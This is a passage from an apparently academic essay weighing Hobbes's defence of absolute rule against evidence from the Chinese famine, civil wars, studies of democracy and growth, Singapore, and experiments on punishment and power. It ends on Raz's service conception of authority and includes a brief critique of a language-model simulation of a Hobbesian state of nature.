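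In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The Party merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farm workers into making steel and building dams. It praised officials who reported record harvests, so officials competed to report them. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was about 200 million. It then demanded grain from the villages as if the reports were true. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took more grain than it had in 1958 and exported over 4 million tonnes.

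At a Party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao in a private letter about the exaggerated reports and the waste. Mao had the letter copied and handed round, treated it as an attack on the Party, and dismissed Peng. The Party then condemned some three million people as "right opportunists". After that, officials could expect the same treatment for reporting hunger, and could keep their posts by reporting a good harvest as long as they found the grain.

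The journalist Yang Jisheng described the results in *Tombstone* (2008). In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people, roughly a million died. Local officials beat villagers they suspected of hiding grain, posted guards to stop them leaving, and held back thousands of letters asking for help. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that the 1959 harvest was still large enough to prevent mass starvation, and that more people died in the rural areas that produced more food per person. They argued that the state set the highest quotas for the areas it expected to produce the most, and could not adjust them when harvests there failed.

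Peng's letter was the sort of private advice that Hobbes thought monarchs were well placed to take, and Mao punished him for it. A ruler's interest in his subjects' prosperity does them little good if everyone who could tell him they are starving is afraid to. Historians disagree about how much Mao knew, and some think he knew enough and carried on. If they are right, nobody's being able to make him stop was a bigger problem than his ignorance. The Party didn't begin to loosen the communes until late 1960 or import large amounts of grain until 1961.

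Local officials failed to register many deaths during China's Great Leap Forward famine, so demographers reconstruct the total number of deaths from later censuses and subtract an estimate of how many people would have died in normal years. The official figures imply about 15 million extra deaths. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated 27 million, Basil Ashton and colleagues 30 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. A few writers in China argue for fewer than 4 million, but most demographers reject this.

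### The famine beside civil wars

The historian Charles Carlton estimated that the English Civil War killed about 190,000 people in England and Wales, more than half of them by disease. Ireland suffered far more in the same years. William Petty, who surveyed the country for the English government, thought it had lost about 40 per cent of its people, though some later historians put the loss nearer 20 per cent. These estimates all include deaths from hunger and disease. China's worst civil war was the Taiping rebellion against the Qing emperors, who were absolute rulers.

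| | Deaths | Share of population | Average share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1642–1651 | 190,000 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Ireland, 1641–1653 | 300,000–620,000 | 20–40% | 1.7–3.3% |
| Taiping rebellion, 1850–1864 | 20–30 million | 5–7% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 15–45 million | 2–7% | 0.8–2.3% |

Even on the lowest estimate here, the famine killed people about twice as fast as the war that Hobbes had in mind when he wrote *Leviathan*. His claim that even the worst government is better than civil war was false for the villagers of Xinyang, who had not brought their suffering on themselves by disobedience, since most had handed over their grain as ordered. But a civil war can be even deadlier than the famine, as it was in Ireland, so a critic cannot claim that bad absolute rule is always the greater danger.

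The weak form of Hobbes's case therefore fails as a claim about every government and every civil war. Someone could still defend it as a claim about likelihoods, since most absolute rulers do not cause famines on this scale. Even in China, life expectancy rose from around 40 in 1950 to over 60 by the late 1970s, despite the famine under Mao. A subject choosing between an absolute ruler and a civil war, without knowing which ruler or which war, might reasonably choose the ruler.

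But people seldom have only those two options, and we can't learn from catastrophes at either extreme how a limited government would have done. France was a parliamentary republic during the First World War, and Widerquist and McCall count its losses, about 4 per cent of the population, among the dangers that states create. China did not have a limited government in 1959, so we can only guess whether an opposition party or a free newspaper would have exposed the false harvest reports in time. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press do not have famines, but we would have to compare many countries to find out whether he is right.

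## Comparisons of welfare under autocracy and democracy

To test Sen's claim across many countries, researchers must first decide which are democracies, and most rely on published scores. The Polity project scores each country every year from −10 to +10, based on how it chooses its leaders, how far other institutions constrain them, and how people take part in politics. Spain scored −7 under Franco and 10 by 1982. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries as free, partly free or not free. An autocracy is roughly a country that scores too low to count as a democracy, but researchers use different thresholds. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, call a leader an autocrat if the country's average Polity score during his rule is below 6. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, normally count a country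 as democratic if its Polity score is positive and Freedom House rates it at least partly free. A country with a Polity score of 3 could therefore be an autocracy in the first study and a democracy in the second.

Neither definition of autocracy matches absolute authority. A ruling party or a group of generals can remove many autocrats, and some autocrats tolerate courts and parliaments with a little power. These studies can therefore show how people tend to fare as rulers face fewer limits, but they offer only indirect evidence of how people fare when rulers face none. Rizio and Skali also leave out periods when nobody controlled a country, such as the worst years of a civil war. This is reasonable in a study of leaders, but Hobbes worried most about those years, so such a study does not refute his argument.

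### Why simple comparisons mislead

In Acemoglu and colleagues' data for 1960 to 2010, average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in other countries, in 2000 dollars. Of every 1,000 children born, 33 died in democracies and 77 in other countries. But democracies and other countries, such as Denmark and Chad, differ in many ways besides their elections. Prosperity may also help a country become democratic or stay that way, in which case democracies would be richer even if democracy had no effect on income.

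Comparing the same country before and after it becomes democratic avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries, but it can overstate democracy's effect on growth. Acemoglu and colleagues found that income usually dips just before a country democratises, perhaps because dictators are easier to overthrow in a slump, so some of the growth that follows may be recovery from the dip.

People who judge autocracy by its famous successes overlook its failures. Easterly and Pennings note in *Leader Value Added* that people cite fast growth when they defend rulers such as Deng Xiaoping in China, Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. Autocrats whose countries stagnated for years have no such admirers abroad, and few foreigners know of them.

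### Income after a country becomes democratic

Acemoglu and colleagues followed 175 countries and counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Their main model predicts a country's income per person from its income in the previous four years and whether it is a democracy. It also adjusts for each country's permanent features, such as geography, and for whatever affected the whole world in a given year. In effect, the model compares each country with its own past, and including earlier income accounts for the slump before democratisation.

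In this model, democracy raises income by about 0.79 per cent in the first year. Each year after that, roughly 96 per cent of the accumulated gain carries over and democracy adds another 0.79 per cent. The gains therefore add up to about 17 per cent after 25 years and to 0.787/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent, in the long run. The long-run figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 35 per cent.

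The model could still overstate democracy's effect if countries that democratise were about to grow faster anyway, for instance because the same reformers who held elections also opened up the economy. The researchers therefore also used the tendency of democracy to spread through a region in waves. A country whose neighbours have recently democratised is more likely to follow them, for reasons that may have little to do with its own economic prospects. The estimated gain from this method was about 25 per cent after 25 years. The paper's overall estimate is about 20 per cent, equivalent to growing 0.7 percentage points a year faster for 25 years, which is too small a difference to detect reliably by watching one country.

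The economist Markus Eberhardt, the best-known critic, showed in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that the results were sensitive to which countries and years were in the sample, since they changed when he dropped a few deliberately chosen observations. He also objected that the model assumes democracy has the same effect everywhere. *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt 2022) let the effect differ between countries and found an average long-run gain of about 10 per cent. In 2019, Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val reanalysed the original data with corrections for statistical bias and got substantially higher estimates than the original ones. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but these reanalyses agree that it is positive. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that democracy works less well in poor countries. This is evidence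 against a reply that a defender of Hobbes might still make, that poor countries need authoritarian rule first. Democracy did, however, seem to help more where more people had been to secondary school.

### How much depends on the ruler

An average across countries is of little use for judging what a particular ruler can do. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) examines 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is hard to interpret. A fatal heart attack or plane crash can happen whatever the state of the economy, so if growth changes more than usual after such deaths, leaders probably make a difference.

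Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an autocrat with one who is better by one standard deviation, about the gap between an average ruler and one in the top sixth, raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. In Mozambique, income per person fell by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in 1986. Leaders' effects on growth were strongest under autocrats who faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, although with only 22 democratic leaders in the sample they might have missed a modest one.

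This result is compatible with Hobbes's picture of a strong king who makes his country rich. It shows that autocrats affect growth, but not whether they do more good than harm. On average, growth did not rise or fall significantly when they died. Rizio and Skali studied the direction of the effect, using 1,268 leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They divided the leaders into fifths by the growth of income per person during their rule. If the type of government made no difference, about 20 per cent of the leaders under each type would fall in each fifth.

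| Growth during the leader's rule | Democratic leaders | Autocrats |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 13.8% | 26.6% |
| Second | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| Third | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Fourth | 23.4% | 16.5% |
| Fastest fifth | 21.4% | 18.5% |

Economic growth varies so much from decade to decade that some rulers would look brilliant even if no ruler had any influence on it. In Rizio and Skali's test, chance alone would make 2.5 per cent of autocrats look unusually good and another 2.5 per cent look unusually bad. They found that 6.8 per cent looked bad, which is more than chance is likely to produce, but only 3.3 per cent looked good, which is too close to 2.5 to distinguish from chance.

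The researchers then checked whether growth had changed when these rulers took power. Under the apparently good rulers it continued much as before, so they may have inherited strong growth. Under the bad ones it fell, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had selected these rulers for poor growth, which made some fall likely. Selecting the good rulers for high growth should likewise have produced an apparent improvement, but there was none.

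### Why the spread matters

Autocracies have had some of the fastest economic growth on record and some of the worst declines. China's income per person grew by 5.9 per cent a year in the decades after Mao's death. In Zaire, income per person fell by more than half under Mobutu Sese Seko, who built up a personal fortune of about $5 billion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that income starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year under a limited government. Under an absolute ruler, it is equally likely to grow by 6 per cent a year or shrink by 2 per cent a year. After 25 years, income is 164 under the limited government and either 429 or 60 under the absolute ruler, an average of about 245. Someone who cared only about average income would choose the absolute ruler, while someone who was mainly afraid of ending up poor would not.

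Hobbes's subject is fearful, so if absolute rule also carries a serious risk of disaster, her caution is a reason to reject it. The example is also too favourable to absolute rulers, since in Rizio and Skali's data growth averaged 1.1 per cent a year under autocrats and 2 per cent under democratic leaders. A subject with a bad ruler may also be stuck with him for a long time, as autocrats stayed in office for nine years on average, compared with fewer than six for democratic leaders.

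Economists disagree about whether rulers cause the spread. According to Rizio and Skali, William Easterly found in 2011 that the quality of leadership varied less in autocracies than in democracies, and concluded that autocrats caused neither the booms nor the slumps. If he is right, successful autocrats are admired for results that were due to luck.

### Singapore

Singapore is the hardest case to dismiss as good fortune. Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister in 1959, and his People's Action Party has governed ever since. Income per person, unadjusted for inflation, rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to more than $50,000 when Lee died in 2015. Infant deaths fell from about 26 per 1,000 births to about 2. Lee thought firm government had made this possible, and in 1992 he told an audience in the Philippines that a developing country needs "discipline more than democracy".

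Lee Kuan Yew's government in Singapore was willing to use power with little restraint. In 1966 it arrested Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, and held him for 23 years without charge or trial. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal ruled that judges could examine the government's grounds for such detentions. The next month parliament, in which the ruling party held 80 of the 81 elected seats, changed the constitution and the law to prevent such review.

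But in some other matters Singapore's government was far from absolute. It had to win elections, though it made life very difficult for its opponents. For more than twenty years after independence, a company that lost a case in Singapore could appeal to judges in London. So, unlike the merchant with her mill, a foreign firm that built a factory there had some assurance that the government would not seize it.

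Singapore also had to compete for foreign firms, because it was a small island with almost no natural resources and the firms it depended on could easily have gone elsewhere. Olson compared an absolute ruler to the owner of every house in the country, but Lee was more like a landlord with rivals. Singapore is therefore good evidence that rulers whom voters are unlikely to remove can govern very well when they need other people's money and skills. A ruler with oil wells or a large captive population has less reason to behave like Lee. Besley and Kudamatsu, whose model Rizio and Skali describe, reach the related conclusion that autocracies do well when a secure group of insiders can dismiss a ruler who performs badly.

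Botswana's economy grew quickly without the methods Lee used in Singapore. The country has held regular multi-party elections since it became independent in 1966, and for the next three decades its economy was among the fastest-growing in the world. One party won every election until 2024, so political competition was limited, but the government did not need to lock up its opponents for decades. Botswana also had diamonds, which may explain some of its growth, so neither country is strong evidence about whether autocracy or democracy produces more growth.

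### Official figures and light at night

Visitors could see Singapore's port and housing for themselves, but elsewhere much of the evidence for an autocrat's success comes from his own officials. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Towns usually get brighter as people build more houses, shops and roads, and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite measurements. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A Becker Friedman Institute summary gives the example of a true growth rate of 2 per cent reported as 2.7 per cent. After twenty years of this, reported income would be about 15 per cent too high.

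Light is a rough measure of income, especially in farming areas, where output can rise without any increase in light. Autocracies might also have economies in which a given amount of light really does mean more income. Martinez allowed for many such differences, and the gap remained. It also grew when governments had more to gain by exaggerating. He reported in an earlier draft of the study that the gap was larger before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and no longer had a reason to look poor. Differences in farming or street lighting would not explain that timing. Democratic governments sometimes overstate growth too, and *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) reports that support for the party in power tends to rise afterwards.

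If autocracies exaggerate their income figures and stop doing so when they become democratic, studies that use official figures probably understate democracy's effect on income. The exaggeration is also a problem for the ruler. The 1937 Soviet census reported fewer people than the leadership wanted, and the state executed the officials in charge. After that, Stalin could not expect his statisticians to report bad news. Mao could not expect honest harvest reports either.

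### Famine and infant deaths

Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. His explanation is that newspapers report that people are starving, and a government that ignores the reports can expect to lose the next election. Preventing a famine is also usually cheap, because famines seldom affect more than a small part of the population, and a government can often save those people by paying for public works or bringing in food. Sen's main example is India, where two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947.

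Whether Sen's claim has exceptions depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. In 2002, between several hundred and several thousand people starved in Malawi, whose elected government had sold most of its grain reserve. Many more died in Bangladesh's 1974 famine, also under an elected government, but the prime minister was already dismantling the country's democracy and set up a one-party state the next year. If Sen's defenders may exclude any country whose democracy was working badly, they could treat famine itself as evidence of that, and then nothing would count against the claim. Even so, no established democracy has had a famine remotely like China's.

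About a million people died in Ireland's famine of the 1840s under a government with a strong parliament, independent courts and a fairly free press. Ireland sent members to that parliament, but very few of the Irish could vote. Limits on the government's power did little for people it did not need to please. This suggests that votes, together with the news, protect people from famine. Defenders of limited government therefore cannot assume that any kind of limit is enough.

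Sen also supplied one of the best arguments for the other side. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared death rates in India and China in ordinary years. Basic health care and food distribution had lowered China's rate so much further that India had nearly four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. Every eight years, these additional deaths equaled the total from the Chinese famine. Opposition parties can embarrass a government over a famine more easily than over chronic malnutrition, which is rarely news.

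More systematic research on infant deaths gives democracy a modest advantage. The political scientist Michael Ross warned in 2006 that earlier studies had left out many autocracies with good health records because other data for them were missing. When he included them, he found little sign that democracy reduced infant or child deaths. A 2012 study by the economist Masayuki Kudamatsu used surveys of mothers in sub-Saharan Africa to compare babies born to the same woman before and after her country democratised. Infant deaths fell by about 12 per 1,000 births, roughly an eighth of the average rate. Using more than two centuries of data, Susumu Annaka and Masaaki Higashijima found in 2021 that political liberalisation benefits infants mainly in the long run. That would help to explain why studies of short periods disagree.

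### Whether divided government leads to civil war

Hobbes could accept lower growth and even somewhat more infant deaths under absolute rule if limited governments kept collapsing into civil war. Håvard Hegre and three colleagues tested something close to that premise in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), using data from 1816 to 1992. They found that civil war was most likely in countries in the middle of the Polity scale and less likely in both harsh autocracies and full democracies. The countries in the middle were at higher risk even when they had not recently changed their form of government, so recent change did not explain all of the risk.

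Hobbes would have recognised part of this pattern. Countries in the middle, much like England in 1642, often have a ruler who is too weak to crush his opponents but strong enough to threaten them, and a parliament that can obstruct him but not replace him. But Hobbes did not expect peace in full democracies, where rulers face the most limits. Hegre and colleagues also found that autocracies were less stable than democracies, which suggests that a country seeking lasting peace should not settle for autocracy.

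In 2008 the political scientist James Vreeland argued that countries in the middle of the Polity scale appeared more prone to civil war largely because of how Polity assigns its scores. Part of the score depends on how people take part in politics, and fighting between rival factions pushes a country's score toward the middle. Suppose a dictatorship scores −7 until two ethnic groups take up arms, and the fighting itself moves the country to −2. A researcher would then find a civil war in the middle of the scale, even though the war produced the middle score. When Vreeland removed the parts of the score that could reflect violence, countries in the middle no longer had a significantly higher risk of civil war.

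Later studies have not fully restored the original finding. Kristian Gleditsch and Andrea Ruggeri reported in 2010 that civil war was more likely after a leader had recently come to power by irregular means, such as a coup. Once they accounted for this, they found that democratic institutions reduced the risk. In 2018, Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu used a method that does not assume any particular pattern in advance. They found that the evidence for more violence under governments between autocracy and democracy was most consistent for minor civil conflicts. The best case for Hobbes is now that such governments have somewhat more small wars. This is a reason to be careful about how a country moves away from autocracy, but it does not make autocracy safer than a well-established democracy.

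Some countries have long kept the peace with the kind of government Hobbes thought impossible. Since 1848, Switzerland has divided power between its cantons, two chambers of parliament, a council of seven and frequent referendums, and it has had no civil war. The United States, whose constitution took effect in 1789, supports Hobbes better. Its states and its federal government each claimed the final authority to decide on secession, and they resolved the dispute through a war that killed about 2 per cent of the population. But the war lasted four years out of more than 230, which is less than 2 per cent of the time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, limited government was the better choice as long as war took up less than about 13 per cent. That example used the welfare of a typical subject, however, and the peaceful years before the war were not good for the millions of people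 enslaved under the constitution.

Many limited governments have failed, so citing Switzerland alone would repeat the mistake of Lee's admirers. Spain's republic collapsed into civil war in 1936. More often, a general or an elected leader takes over, as Hitler did in Germany in 1933, and the country gets the kind of ruler Hobbes recommended rather than the war he feared. Wealth seems to make a great difference. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy fell between 1950 and 1990 in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The collapse premise is therefore most plausible for poor countries with new institutions, such as Somalia in the 1960s, but a ruler strong enough to prevent the collapse may be just as hard to find there.

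## Experiments on power, punishment and consent

In experiments with volunteers and small sums of money, researchers can randomly assign who gets power and how much. The groups they compare should therefore not differ in wealth and history as Denmark and Chad do. Nobody can run a similar experiment on a country by giving half of it an absolute ruler and the other half a limited one, then comparing the halves thirty years later.

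### Plunder without a ruler

The economist Bart Wilson has worked on several laboratory versions of the state of nature. In one, with Benjamin Powell in 2008, people could produce or plunder, and nobody enforced agreements. For *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, a later paper, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave participants goods they could use to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. In some sessions participants could also form groups and pool what they had. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued in 1974 that people without a state would join protective associations, and that a minimal state could grow out of them without violating anyone's rights. In this later experiment, the chance to form groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. This supports Hobbes, who thought that small bands could not keep their members safe.

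In *Competition or Collusion*, Wilson describes an experiment in which elites could extract tribute from peasants. The elites fought one another much more when they had greater access to the peasants, but took markedly more tribute when their access was limited, presumably because they had fewer rivals to worry about. So peace among the elites did not make the peasants better off, which is a problem for anyone who treats peace as a sufficient measure of welfare.

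### Elected and random monitors

Most experiments on enforcement use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund, often by doubling it, and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by giving nothing, but everyone does better if everyone gives.

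According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a large version of this game involved 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In this experiment, reported in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Baldassarri and Grossman gave some groups a monitor who could punish players. Some of these groups elected their monitor, and the researchers picked the other monitors at random. Grossman and Baldassarri's companion article, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, reports that a punishing authority from inside the community made farmers cooperate more. Baldassarri and Grossman also found that farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to a random one. They attribute this to the elected monitors' legitimacy, though the farmers may also have elected people who were better at the job.

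The Ugandan experiment supports Hobbes's case for a punisher, but not for an absolute one. The monitors could punish farmers within the game, but they could not change its rules or make themselves monitors for life, and cooperation still increased. The experiment did not include an absolute monitor, so we cannot tell whether one would have done better. But people can get some of the benefits of enforcement without accepting an absolute enforcer.

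### Handing over the power to punish

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, came closer to Hobbes's covenant by letting people transfer their power to punish to someone else. They put 350 participants into groups of five for twenty rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money, worth half a euro in total, and could give some or all of it to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the group. A player who gave one unit got back only 0.3 of it. Each player ended the round with 20 units if nobody gave anything and 30 if everybody gave everything.

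Players could then pay to punish one another. Each started with a power of 1, so spending one unit on punishment cost the target one unit. In 27 groups, players could transfer some or all of this power before each round. A player who received all of another's power could take two units from a target for each unit spent, and the player who gave it away could take none. In 16 groups, everyone's power stayed at 1. The remaining 27 groups had no choice about transfers. Each was assigned the same distribution of power, player by player and round by round, as one of the groups that did have a choice.

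Players began by contributing about half of what they had. Contributions then fell steadily in the groups with equal power and rose slightly in the groups that chose their own transfers. They also fell in the groups with imposed transfers, at a rate not significantly different from that under equal power. Concentrated power therefore sustained cooperation only when the players had chosen who would hold it.

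However, this does not show that consent itself made the difference. Players who could choose tended to give power to people who had contributed generously and punished those who had not. Cooperation still declined in 10 of the 27 groups that could choose, mostly because power did not end up with a reliable punisher. In the groups with imposed transfers, power went to whoever held the same position as a powerful player in another group. These rulers may have failed because they were unsuited to the role. A competent ruler whom nobody had chosen might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

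The successful groups did not make a Hobbesian covenant either, because players could take their power back in the next round. They were more like Hampton's shop owner who hires a manager than like one who sells the shop. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), groups needed no formal transfer of power and tacitly left the punishing to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing.

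*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) gives Hobbes better support. The researchers sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had behaved in an earlier game. Each group then played under an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the researchers fixed the rules and made the punishments severe, even the uncooperative groups contributed a lot. When the uncooperative groups could vote on how the institution developed, they did not solve the problem of cooperation. This fits the suggestion that shortsighted people might dismiss a ruler for doing his job. But the researchers had written the fixed rules to make people contribute to the common good and did not want to keep the fund for themselves, and a population that gives up its vote cannot count on having rulers like that.

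A monopoly on punishment doesn't always increase cooperation. In Fischer, Grechenig and Meier's *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (2016), players who could all punish one another often punished people who had cooperated. A central punisher did not, but cooperation was no higher. When players had somewhat unreliable information about who had contributed, punishment among equals escalated and wasted a lot of money, but it also kept cooperation going for longer. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni's *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (2015) also found that the success of central punishment depended partly on how well players could observe one another's contributions.

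### Leaders who can profit

Powerful players in Gross and colleagues' game could make others poorer but could not take their money, and they earned less than their group's average because they paid for the punishing. Hobbes's sovereign, by contrast, can keep what he takes. The review article *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from punishing. A flat fee limits what a ruler can gain from punishing, and nobody can enforce that limit on an absolute ruler.

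Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested what people do when they can enrich themselves at others' expense and nobody can stop them. In the first of two experiments, 478 students at a Swiss business school took part, and the researchers picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader divided money once, anonymously, with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. A leader with one follower chose from these options, measured in points that the researchers later exchanged for cash:

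| Option | Leader gets | Follower gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 380 |

Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and only some had a fourth, very selfish option. Leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice about 39 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the fourth option, and 78 per cent with both.

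The researchers conclude that power corrupts, but two other explanations could explain part of the increase. The fourth option was selfish, so leaders who picked at random would have made a selfish choice half the time instead of a third, an increase of about 17 percentage points. The actual increases were 17 and 20. Also, with three followers, the ordinary selfish option took only 20 points from each instead of 60 from one person, which a leader might mind less. This second explanation is little comfort to subjects, because real rulers can also spread a loss over so many people that each loses only a little.

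The second experiment set a clearer standard for leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option as the responsible one, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then divided money over three stages of five rounds each. All began with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 were chosen at random to receive two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

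Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option themselves, 47 per cent of those with little power never made a selfish choice in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was stronger among leaders with more testosterone. Mead (2018) followed up by studying whether power makes such people more narcissistic, which might explain the stronger effect, but did not repeat the original experiment.

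More than half of the leaders with little power also broke their own standard at least once. Many people seem to take from others when nothing stops them, even if they have only one person to take from.

This is weaker evidence against the interest premise than it looks. Unlike Hobbes's king, the leaders in these experiments did not need their followers, and the followers could not work less, flee or rebel. The experiments therefore show how far conscience restrains a ruler who has no other reason to hold back. Hobbes also relied partly on the sovereign's conscience, but conscience was not enough to restrain most of these leaders.

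### Simulations with artificial agents

Researchers cannot ethically make volunteers fight over food, but they can simulate such fights with software. The preprint *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from a simulation of nine agents controlled by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent started with ten units of land and two of food, and needed one unit of food a day. Each day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away.

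An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it resisted, its chance of winning depended on its strength relative to the robber's. If it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take its food and land at will and was supposed to protect it from others.

In each of the four runs with the standard settings, all the agents eventually came under a single ruler, in one case after 21 days. Across 85 runs, many of them with altered settings, robberies fell from 39 per cent of all actions before there was a single ruler to about 4 per cent afterwards, while farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to come under a single ruler, and sometimes never did.

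The rules made this outcome very likely. A subordinate could never withdraw its submission or choose another superior, and if its superior submitted to another agent, the subordinate came under that agent too. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise. The agents could keep fighting or end up under one ruler, but they had no way to set up a court or a council. The instructions also forbade subordinates to resist their superior, so the rules themselves caused some of the fall in violence. Dai and colleagues reported how often agents robbed, traded and farmed, but not how much food or land the subordinates kept, so the results do not show how well the subordinates fared.

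The model's training text also almost certainly included Hobbes's *Leviathan* or many summaries of it, and the researchers instructed the agents to distrust strangers, seek glory and avoid violent death. An agent that submits to a stronger one may just be continuing a familiar story. A better test would leave out these themes, let agents withdraw their submission and give them other ways to keep the peace. It would also use newer models, since GPT-3.5 is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, which may behave quite differently. Dai and colleagues warn against treating their simulation as direct evidence about human societies.

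Agents that learn without any text avoid this problem. Long's (2019) Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, used simple programs that learned from numerical rewards by trial and error. They learned to cooperate under a sovereign, but Long had built majority voting and the sovereign into the simulation. The result shows that such a ruler can help simple agents cooperate, but does not show that they would come up with one themselves.

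### The experimenter above the ruler

The human experiments paid small sums of real money. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned $59 on average, which is a lot for a student but far less than a king's revenue. Larger sums might tempt leaders more, or make them think harder about the harm they were doing. The games were also short, and no leader had to worry about old age, an heir or an ambitious general, so the experiments cannot test the claims by Olson and Debs about how rulers behave when they fear losing power.

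It is also impossible to create an absolute ruler in a laboratory. The Swiss leaders could choose any option on the list but could not add one, and the researchers would have stepped in if a leader had threatened a follower. Even the participants who plundered one another did so under rules that someone else enforced. By Hobbes's reasoning, the researcher was the sovereign in all of these experiments. Hobbes could therefore say that the Ugandan monitors succeeded only because they had a sovereign behind them. But researchers normally answer to a university, an ethics committee and the courts, so they were not absolute sovereigns either.

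## Whether better results give a right to command

Suppose, despite much of the evidence so far, that an absolute ruler could give people safer and better lives than any other available government. According to the welfare premise, this would be enough to justify his authority. But a doctor who knows what her patient should eat has no right to order him to eat it, so a defender of the premise has to explain why a ruler who knows best is different. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential theory of when one person's help gives her authority over another. His theory should appeal to a defender of Hobbes, because it implies that people can have a duty to obey a ruler they never agreed to.

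### The service conception

Raz thought that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have good reason to do. He called this the service conception and set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Its main claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first person's orders as binding than by trying to follow those reasons himself.

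For Raz, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A driver on ice has a reason to slow down even if she can't see it. People's reasons include their duties to others, so a ruler can serve a man in Raz's sense by making him pay a tax that leaves him poorer. Raz's thesis is therefore broader than the welfare premise, but it also justifies authority by the good that comes of obeying.

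Raz added two claims about how authority works, which he illustrated with an arbitrator. Suppose the two farmers on the river ask an arbitrator to decide who owns a strip of meadow. By the dependence thesis, she should decide on the basis of reasons that already apply to the farmers, such as what their deeds say. By the pre-emption thesis, her ruling replaces those reasons rather than adding to them. If a farmer weighed the ruling against his own reading of the deeds, he would be reopening the dispute, and there would have been no point in asking her. He may still think she was wrong, but he should act on her ruling.

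Finally, under the independence condition, no one has authority over matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they decide badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose a man's friends better than he can. It matters more that he chooses them himself, so the psychologists have no authority over his friendships.

Raz was partly answering Wolff, who thought that anyone who obeys an authority neglects her duty to judge for herself. Raz argued that a person who knows she is ignorant or biased about something may judge that she will act better by following someone else.

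### A doctor and a tax office

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) imagines that someone has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot carry out the resuscitation himself but can tell another passenger how. She has a duty to try to save the sick man, and she will do it much better by following the doctor's orders than by guessing. She therefore ought to do what the doctor says because he says it. But his authority covers only the resuscitation and ends with the emergency, so she could refuse if he then told her to swap seats with him.

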